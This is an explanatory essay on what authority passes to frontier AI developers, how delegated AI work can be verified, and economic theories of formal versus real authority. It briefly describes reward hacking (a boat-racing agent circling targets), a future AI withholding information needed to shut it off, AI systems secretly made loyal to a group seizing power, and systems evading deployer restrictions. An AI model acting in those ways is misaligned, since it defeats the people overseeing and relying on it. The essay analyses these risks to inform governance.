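# Private developers of frontier AI: what society hands over, what authority it keeps, and how AI systems can be verified

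## What is delegated, to whom, and what verification means

A few private companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people and institutions increasingly let those systems prepare or make decisions for them. The systems write software, prove theorems, answer medical and legal questions and draft official letters. Users rely on choices that a company made, often in private, and can change later. This raises the questions of what power passes to the companies, what power everyone else keeps, and how outsiders could check whether a system does what it should. These questions belong together because a right to switch a system off is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it.

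### Reasoning models and their makers

Each of these systems contains a model, a large network of numbers called weights that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Nobody writes the rules inside it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers collect and clean a huge body of text and other data and then run "pre-training", which adjusts the weights to fit the patterns in that data over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. During post-training, the next stage, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not. A model acquires much of its conduct at this stage, including what it refuses to do.

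Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem in many steps before it answers or acts. The text it produces along the way is its "chain of thought". The same survey prints a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer line by line. A reasoning system tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Both explanations were equally fluent, so a reader could not tell from fluency alone which answer was right.

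Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the ability to reason to large amounts of training on tasks with verifiable answers and to more computation when the model is used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024. Since then, the best score on its index of general ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The two kinds of model have also become harder to distinguish. Real Python's *reasoning model*, a reference entry for programmers, describes reasoning as increasingly a setting that customers adjust on a general-purpose model. An agent combines such a model with tools (a browser, a memory, access to files) and software that lets it use them repeatedly, so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision.

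A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) also defines the frontier by ability, with no fixed threshold of computing power. As of December 2026, three American companies clearly qualify, namely Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT-6) and Google (Gemini 4). Their best models scored 66.3%, 71% and 71.6% respectively on a chart-reading test published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for tax work. Allowing a one-year lag adds more companies, probably including some of the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

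### How an answer reaches its user

The developer makes several more decisions between training a model and offering it to users. It tests the model internally and may use it inside the company long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders know particularly little about models used only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer also builds a system around the model, adding a chat window, web access, and filters that block certain inputs and outputs. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models.

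Once a model is released, business customers commonly get access through a programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the developer's service and receives text back, but they don't receive the model's weights. The customer becomes the deployer when it adds its own instructions and documents and offers the result to its staff or the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes one such company, the legal-software firm Harvey, on how the model did in early testing on legal tasks. Finally, a person reads the model's answer and acts on it, or an agent acts directly. Developers keep adjusting the model and the system after release, so what a customer uses in March may differ from what it tried in January.

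The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The developer can then neither recall the weights nor see what people do with them.

### Capability and control

Capability and control both pass to private developers, but for different reasons. Capability means being able to build and run frontier AI systems, while control means deciding how they behave, who gets them and when.

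The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so capability goes to those who can pay for it. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is cheaper, and some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples. But it depends on someone having already built the stronger model, so it spreads capability without advancing the frontier.

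Developers exercise control through what look like ordinary product decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic released a public version of a model that, less than three months earlier, it had judged too disruptive for any existing safeguards and had opened to only a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the model's successor is released under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. This may well be prudent, but a company still decides which applicants get access. Google imposes its terms on public bodies more bluntly. Ortutay's *Google will cut off search access for students* reported in November 2026 that pupils who use Google's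 classroom software will lose access to its search engine unless their school system opts in to AI.

An organization can have either capability or control without the other. A company that publishes a model's weights still knows how to build the next model, but it gives up control over who runs the published one. A legislature can claim some control by statute without being able to train a model.

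### What delegation leaves behind

To delegate is to let another party, human or machine, make or prepare a decision on one's behalf. The definition includes preparation because whoever drafts a decision has so much influence over it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegation from splitting up a task because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where delegation means a transfer of duties, and translates the idea into permissions that software can enforce. An agent might have authority only for European data, only until a certain date, or only once several people have approved. Without such limits, users delegate more than they appear to. Because they instruct agents in loose everyday language, they also give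 them considerable authority over how to do the task, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out.

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation narrowly, as adopting an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with little independent checking. Looking something up does not count. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common delegation is, because most studies record what people intend or report rather than what they do. By their definition, an official using the same software might delegate on a busy day but not on a quiet one, when there is more time to check. This makes rules harder to write, but the definition identifies the cases where the AI has moved from preparing a decision to making it.

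Residual authority is what the delegating party keeps. It consists of five powers:

- **To know:** to learn that a system is in use, which one it is, and when it changes.
- **To inspect:** to look past what the supplier volunteers, at records, test results or the system itself.
- **To set conditions:** to fix in advance what the system may do, with which data and under whose signature.
- **To stop:** to halt it, in one case or in all of them.
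- **To replace:** to get the work done by other means, whether another company's model or people.

The power to replace supports the other four. A customer with no alternative will hesitate to stop a system, and a supplier who sees this has less reason to accept conditions or inspection. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends that those responsible ensure before deployment that human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback to an earlier version and shutdown will remain possible. It also recommends that responsibilities follow each party's actual control, which requires working out who controls what. One party can hold all five powers as rights (formal authority) while another effectively controls what is decided (real authority).

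### Claims and how to check them

Verification means establishing that a stated claim about a system is true, using evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from evaluation, which measures or describes a system whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. Verification requires a claim, such as "the drafts are accurate", and a specification, which states what the system should do and so defines "accurate". For example, the specification might require each draft to cite the law in force and take account of every document in the file. Verification also requires evidence and a checker, a person or program able to judge that evidence, preferably with no stake in the result.

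How hard it is to verify delegated work depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues consider mathematical proofs and formally verified code easy to verify, because an automatic check can confirm the work even if the buyer does not trust its source. Open-ended research is much harder and requires either a trusted supplier or expensive human oversight. They treat reversibility as a separate question, since sending an email can do harm that drafting it cannot.

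One might also check any of four things. An *answer* is a single output, such as a proof or a letter, and one can sometimes check it without knowing where it came from. A *model* is a particular set of weights, and a claim about it, such as "it seldom invents citations", covers countless possible inputs, of which any test samples only a few. A *running service* is whatever responds when the customer's software sends a request. It consists of a model plus filters and instructions, runs on somebody else's computers, and may change from one day to the next. A *company* is the organisation that trains, guards and alters all of this, including models it uses only in-house.

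Evidence about one of the four is not enough to verify the next. A model can give a hundred correct answers and still be unsound, the service may run a different model from the one that was tested, and confirming that it runs the promised model does not establish who inside the company can change it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for conclusions about a whole system or company that rest on one part of it. They add that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because systems change so often. Governments are not yet well equipped for this work. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, most had reasonable institutions on paper but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

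### A benefits agency buys a model

Suppose a public agency pays unemployment benefit and hears 1,000 appeals a month from people it has turned down. It buys access to a commercial reasoning model through an API. For each appeal, the model processes the file and the hearing transcript and drafts a decision with reasons. An official, the referee, accepts, edits or rejects the draft and signs the final decision, which the agency sends out in its own name.

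| Matter | Who decides | What the agency would need to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The developer, through training and safeguards; the agency adds instructions within those limits | That drafts apply current law to the whole file and treat like cases alike |
| Updates | The developer, unless the contract fixes a version or requires notice | That today's service runs the model the agency tested |
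| Access | The developer chooses its customers, prices and permitted uses; the agency chooses which staff use the tool and which data go in | That claimants' files go only where the contract allows |
| The individual case | The referee | That referees have the time and material to reject a draft, and sometimes do |
| Shutdown | Either side: the agency can stop using the service, the developer can withdraw it | That the agency could still decide appeals the next morning |

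According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, Nevada's employment agency was weeks away in March 2026 from introducing a Google-run tool like the one in this example, at a total price of $2.6 million. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the tool compares the transcript of a video hearing with earlier cases and with state and federal law and recommends a decision, and a referee then verifies the findings.

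Nevada's contract contains a specification of sorts. It requires a 90% success rate, measured by how many of the tool's decisions state workers judge correct. For the imaginary agency, that standard would allow about 100 wrong drafts a month. It doesn't specify how many of the errors can be refusals of people who qualify rather than payments to people who don't, or whether errors can cluster in the difficult files. Nevada's agency has tested the tool on old appeals. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents, but the agency's director said both faults had been fixed.

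Customers' claims about an AI system can need checking as much as the developer's. In its award application *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed that the assistant had cut the turnaround of decisions by up to 75% and had already led to quicker payments. The following March, the agency had still not put the tool into service, because it was not accurate enough, so the 75% figure can hardly describe live appeals.

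The application also stresses that referees "retain complete decision-making authority", but whether they can use it depends largely on how much time they have. Nevada officials estimate that the tool takes five minutes to produce a ruling and a human takes 10 to 30 more to review it, while a ruling without AI takes anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. On those figures, the simplest appeals take longer with the tool, and the savings come from the complicated ones, where a referee has most to check. Reviewing 1,000 drafts a month would take the imaginary agency roughly 170 to 500 hours, which an agency short of staff will try to reduce. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department has already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, says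 that AI will not replace its human claims processors, though *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also relays a lawmaker's account of staff complaints about incorrect output. If the imaginary agency lets its experienced referees go, it will still have the right to stop the service but will no longer be able to replace it.

The claimant keeps less authority than the agency. Nevada controls the encryption keys and requires that data stay in the continental United States, but it can put an appeal through the tool without the claimant's consent. The claimant also can't count on a judge to redo the referee's work. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a law-journal article on the Nevada plan, notes that a district court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Getting an official error reversed can already take months. *Deloitte-run systems denied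 Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a Michigan woman who was eligible for public health insurance, but whom the state refused in 2025 because of an error with its benefits system. It took her months to get the decision reversed, even though she had been a bank manager and was at ease with computers.

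## Theories of delegation and why a formal right to decide can lose its force

The referee who signs decisions on unemployment appeals has the formal right to reject the model's draft. Economists asked whether such a right changes any decisions long before anyone delegated decisions to software. They study the question as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal (an owner, a client, a ministry) has an agent act on her behalf, but the agent knows things she doesn't and wants somewhat different things.

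In theory, the principal could write a contract that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which applies research on incomplete contracts to AI, explains why nobody manages to do this. People can't foresee every case, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Rewarding only what is easy to measure can make matters worse. A repair shop that pays its mechanics per completed repair gives them a reason to tell customers that sound cars need work.

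### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then learns that a second print run would pay. If the contract has no clause on a second run, the owner of the press decides. For Grossman and Hart, owning something means holding these residual control rights. (Residual authority, as defined earlier, doesn't require owning anything.)

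Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. A long-term contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal. Ten years later ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine can therefore supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The plant can renegotiate, but it has no good alternative nearby, so it pays heavily for the change. Economists call this "hold-up". Buying the mine in advance would have let the plant's owner order low-ash coal, though Hart adds that the purchase would be worth little if the mine's manager were indispensable, because she could still demand a huge raise for complying.

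Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce the owner's right to the power to exclude others from the asset. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a client can only "fire" the whole firm, people and equipment together. Ownership therefore affects what people will invest in. In their example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the only passenger rich enough to want it. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both skipper and passenger. He expects a third of the gain, 80, which is less than his cost, so he doesn't learn it. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the passenger, expects half, 120, and learns the cuisine.

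An agency that rents a model through an API is such a client. The developer owns the weights, so it decides how cautious the next version should be unless the contract covers this. The agency can stop buying, but it can't keep the model and dismiss the team that changed it. The more the agency has rebuilt its procedures around one model, the more its position resembles the power plant's.

The developer faces a similar problem with the model itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training, as an incomplete contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. In another example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path, because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract also omits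 vases would walk around it, because law and custom supply the missing term that people who break things lose money or reputation, or are at least embarrassed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms, as people do. Current language models have learned many norms from human writing, so cases like the vase are probably no longer hard. Cases on which people disagree are harder, such as how much doubt should count in a claimant's favour. In those cases the developer's training settles what the customer's instructions leave open, and the customer may never notice.

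### The arithmetic of real authority

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). In its model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until someone studies them. At least one would do serious damage, so neither party picks at random. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each must put in more effort to raise that probability.

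The principal always has the formal right to decide. With probability E she is informed and chooses her favourite option. With probability (1−E)e she is uninformed and the agent is informed. He then proposes his favourite, and she accepts it for fear of picking something worse herself, so he effectively decides. In the remaining cases neither is informed and nothing happens.

| | E | e | Principal decides | Agent decides | No project |
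|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed principal, middling agent | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overloaded principal, very able agent | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.045 |

The agent's share of decisions more than quadruples between the two rows, although the principal has signed nothing away.

She may not mind having less control. Let B be what she gains from her own favourite project and αB what she gains on average from the agent's, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before accounting for her effort, she can expect EB + (1−E)eαB. This is (0.6 + 0.2α)B in the first row and (0.1 + 0.855α)B in the second, which are equal when α is about 0.76. Having less control leaves her better off if α is higher than that, because more gets done and most of it suits her, and worse off if α is lower. But a principal who has stopped looking will find it hard to notice when α falls.

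The same theory explains why E tends to fall as agents improve. The principal keeps studying until the burden of a little more study equals its benefit to her, which is (1−αe)B. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that benefit from 0.6B to 0.24B. A referee who checks less after the drafting tool improves may therefore be acting sensibly. Aghion and Tirole list other pressures that reduce checking, including overload, urgent decisions and, often, the presence of several principals who share the benefit of checking and leave the work to one another. They mention outside members of a thesis jury who first see the work when it is finished and by then usually have to accept it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that in high-volume settings the machine may supply the framing and the alternatives as well as the default recommendation, so even a conscientious reviewer starts from the case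 as the machine has presented it.

A right to stop the agent later also has limits. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent act but can reverse his decision at some loss to herself. She reverses it only when the damage exceeds that loss. An agency that would need six months to return to manual appeals will therefore tolerate many bad drafts.

The theory applies only partly to AI. Aghion and Tirole's agent works harder when he expects less interference, which partly compensates the principal for losing control. Being overruled by a referee doesn't reduce a drafting model's effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the point could matter for a future AI that acts strategically, since it might withhold the information people need to switch it off. The theory also assumes that an uninformed agent admits his ignorance, but language models often produce a fluent draft anyway.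 If the principal accepts those drafts too, the machine's share in the second row rises from 0.855 towards 0.9, and the increase consists of guesses.

The formula also assumes that the uninformed principal approves what the agent proposes. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that, when some proposals would harm her, she can instead refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful ones. This works only with what they call hard information, which the principal can verify. For example, a referee who can check a cited statute and a quoted page of the transcript can make her signature conditional on them, even if she could not have written the ruling herself. So a formal right keeps some of its force without full expertise, provided the holder can demand evidence and test it.

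### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the price of that testing. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of having people verify the result, which human time and experience limit. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

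| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Early commercial AI fell mostly in the first zone, producing chat, images and short pieces of code that a user can check in seconds. As tasks become longer and more consequential, more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone, where Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy systems without verifying them because doing so is profitable.

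Suppose checking a piece of work costs a firm $10 and catches every error. Two pieces in a hundred contain a serious error, which costs the firm $100 and other people $900. On average, each check would prevent $20 in losses, but only $2 of that would be the firm's, so the firm skips the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms bear more of the damage.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because people become experts by first doing routine work, which AI is taking over. Meanwhile, senior staff are turning their know-how into training data for their replacements. One AI could verify another instead, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, in which case their agreement would create false confidence.

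The widening gap follows from assuming that verification remains limited by human time. Computers can check some work, such as formal proofs, so checking can keep pace with better automation there. Legal work seems to fit the assumption better. By Nevada's estimates, reviewing a draft already takes at least twice as long as producing it, so even an instant draft would save little time.

### From single decisions to public control

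*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from offices to whole societies, and bases its argument more on dependence than on information. People steer economies and states explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems have always needed human work. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments depend on taxpayers, on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and on officials who apply the law with some discretion.

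Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes over most of this work, governments will have less reason to heed their citizens, even if elections continue. They expect competition to drive the change, since a firm or state that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. People might stay rich but lose their influence or, in the extreme case, struggle to obtain land, energy and food.

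Their closest historical comparison is the "rentier state", which lives on income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens' consent. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that already work may well outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them, but nobody has seen what happens when that dependence approaches zero.

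*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster way for formal authority to lose its force. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse. A small group with enough capable AI systems could seize one without that cooperation, especially if it had exclusive access to the best systems or had secretly built loyalty to itself into systems that others use.

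That group might be a company. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that the leading developers have stayed within a few months of one another. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, however, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. The leader might then sell its systems to police and armed forces that have no other defence against AI attacks, or keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons. The post proposes requiring developers to sell any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls against secret changes. A third party would need to verify compliance with both requirements.

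### What holds developers back

Competition is the most obvious check, but it protects customers from developers better than it ensures that people still exercise judgment. According to a VoxEU column on Hart's work, residual control rights matter little when contracts are complete and no relationship is worth more than its alternatives, and the ability to shop around then matters more. An agency that can switch models in a week has little to fear from hold-up. But switching doesn't make its referees any better informed, and rival models may share the same faults. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe the risk of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and society is worse off even though each of them has become more accurate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition among the agency's own peers also rewards whoever spends least on oversight.

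An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines holds the power to exclude others from that copy, which makes it something like an owner in Hart and Moore's theory rather than just a client. This greatly reduces the risk of hold-up. It helps much less when a company keeps a far stronger model to itself, and an official short of time can rubber-stamp an open model's draft as easily as a closed one's.

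The state can also use force. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership allows for this, since owners hold only the rights that the government hasn't taken from them. A government can fine a developer, license it, or seize its data centres. But as with Hart's indispensable manager, seizing the machines doesn't secure the cooperation of the people who know how to train and run the models. A state also needs officials who can tell whether the company has obeyed. These are reasons for a government to keep its own experts, but they don't show that coercion would fail. Today's companies depend on courts, power supplies and staff within the state's reach, so the argument that a company could overpower a government rests heavily on the jump in ability that the blog post describes.

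Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect advanced AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and control to stay with those who deploy it. They accept that approving every output by hand tends to end in rubber-stamping or in losing to a less careful competitor, but they regard this as an extreme form of oversight and only one of several. Deployers can also restrict what a system may touch, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this is a way to raise α without raising E, because the principal narrows the options so that even the agent's favourite is tolerable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, disputes both the slow spread and the claim that control is enough when a system's own aims may be wrong. For drafting appeals, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more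 convincing than the reply, since an agency can bar the tool from issuing payments or closing a case. Their argument is weaker where the useful options are too varied to list in advance, which is the incomplete-contract problem again.

People may also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes things worse. They therefore describe a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies provoked movements, countermovements and sudden changes of attitude, and people may react to AI's expected effects before they occur. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one system spreads to the others. Jedlička's argument makes an unopposed slide look unlikely, but historical analogies don't show whether the opposition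 would win.

### Which premises evidence could overturn

The formula (1−E)e is arithmetic and holds wherever its assumptions do. The assumptions, and most of the premises on both sides, are empirical.

| Premise | Who needs it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed overseers accept what the AI proposes | Those who fear lost control | Overseers regularly send back drafts they can't assess and ask for evidence |
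| Overseers check less as systems improve | Those who fear lost control | Review time and the share of errors caught hold steady after upgrades |
| Verification stays tied to human time | Catalini and colleagues | Cheap automatic checks spread to open-ended work and catch what the producing model missed |
| Governments heed citizens because they need their work and taxes | Kulveit and colleagues | Rights and public services survive a steep, lasting fall in labour's share of income |
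| A lead of months can become decisive | Planned Obsolescence | AI greatly accelerates research and rivals still catch up within months |
| Customers can leave | Those who rely on competition | Customers stay through unwelcome changes because moving would take years |
| Governments can compel a developer | Those who rely on state power | A developer defies an order at no cost, or officials can't tell whether it complied |
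| Deployers can keep a system within limits | Narayanan and Kapoor | Systems repeatedly get around restrictions that their deployers believed secure |

Evidence on the first two premises is the easiest to collect. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents and correcting for proposals that agents withhold because they expect refusal. For an AI system, the count alone is ambiguous. If referees reject 1% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the referees may have stopped reading. An agency could find out which by slipping in drafts it knows to be wrong.

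## What the figures and surveys show about private capability and public reliance

Most of the other premises concern whole industries and populations, which nobody can test so neatly, so the evidence consists of counts, estimates and surveys. Model releases and chip sales leave public traces, so there is fairly good evidence on who can build AI systems. Evidence on how far people rely on those systems is much weaker, because a decision to trust an answer usually goes unrecorded.

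### Who builds the leading models

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities together built five, and academic researchers on their own built one. The report classes the remaining two as "other". It has no separate category for governments, so a model from a ministry or a national laboratory would presumably be one of those two. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 42 of the 95.

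Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list isn't a census. It is a poor guide to models that companies or armies keep secret, because nobody can cite them. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". The University of Illinois and Hong Kong Polytechnic University both appear among the organisations, though neither trains rivals to GPT-6 or Claude. Control of the very best models is probably more concentrated than the figure of 42 in 95 indicates.

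The national figures are less reliable. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. The full report lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025, while Stanford HAI's web page on the same subject lists 59 and 35. Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, which may explain the difference. The United States leads in both counts, but a change of five or ten models from one year to the next means little.

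Companies are also publishing less about how they build their models. Companies and other developers released 80 of the 95 models without training code, and only four with open-source training code. The most common form of release was API access, used for 45 models. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of training data or the length of training. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training, but they can't repeat or audit the work.

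One result shows, however, that an organisation without the largest companies' budgets can partly match their models, though later. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful selection of its training data. This does not establish general parity, and Grok 4 dates from July 2025.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

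Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI uses chipmakers' reported revenue to work out how many chips they delivered, then divides those chips among buyers. Nvidia, the largest supplier, has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half between them and checks the result against the buyers' own capital spending.

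Epoch adds up different kinds of chip by converting each into the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many simple operations per second. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is. The dataset also misses some owners and leaves out chips smuggled into China. If most of the missing chips belong to smaller buyers, the true share of the five is somewhat below 71%.

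When OpenAI rents computers from Microsoft, Epoch AI's ownership figures count the chips as Microsoft's. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates five developers' chip use separately, drawing on disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and studies of large data centres.

| Developer | Use in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Whose chips, mainly |
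|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Its own |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and cloud customers. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but Epoch AI also concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to others besides the frontier developers, though it thinks the developers' share could become much larger within a few years.

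OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud companies, so in Hart and Moore's terms they depend on those companies roughly as the benefits agency depends on them. Owning the machines doesn't in itself enable a cloud company to train Claude, but the company can decline to renew a lease, and Anthropic's suppliers include Google, a direct competitor. Renting from several suppliers limits this risk, and Anthropic has recently added SpaceX. A government that wants to restrain a developer can also approach the data centre's owner, whose large physical assets are hard to move. There is even less choice further up the supply chain, where a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

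Public alternatives look small beside these sums. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investments this year. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, proposes a network of modest AI systems run by public libraries, union branches and similar bodies, each with a cap on its computing power and a charter that expires unless the community renews it. The full version would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or at most 2% a year of what the cloud companies spend. Stanger rightly concludes that the plan is affordable, but OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, so the network's five-year budget would pay for only one to one and a half years of a single developer's computing. Such a network could give people an alternative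 for everyday questions, but it couldn't train a frontier model and isn't meant to.

Universities are not an obvious check on private developers either. Stanger once favoured them as independent governors of AI but now rejects the idea, because the leading ones depend on frontier developers for computing power and research credits. The 2025 list includes only one academic model, which is consistent with that argument.

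### How far behind the open models are

If anyone can download a model almost as good as the best, a developer's control over access matters less. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on its index of general ability. An earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

To calculate the lag for each date, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent day on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of those runs, which is a generous threshold. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025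 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The plausible ranges of Kimi and Gemini overlap a great deal, so Kimi may well count as Gemini's equal under the 5% rule. When Epoch requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even this may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The index also includes only models with enough public results, so the four-month gap excludes any models the leading companies keep to themselves.

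The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity as of October 2026 and about seven for a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used specific hacking tasks and simulated networks to estimate a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The two cybersecurity estimates roughly agree even though they come from different tests, which makes each more credible.

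Whether half a year is long depends on what one needs the model for. An agency that drafts appeals could use a model that is six months behind, and would gain a copy that nobody can alter or withdraw. In computer security, AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards. That time may be of limited use. In October, Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

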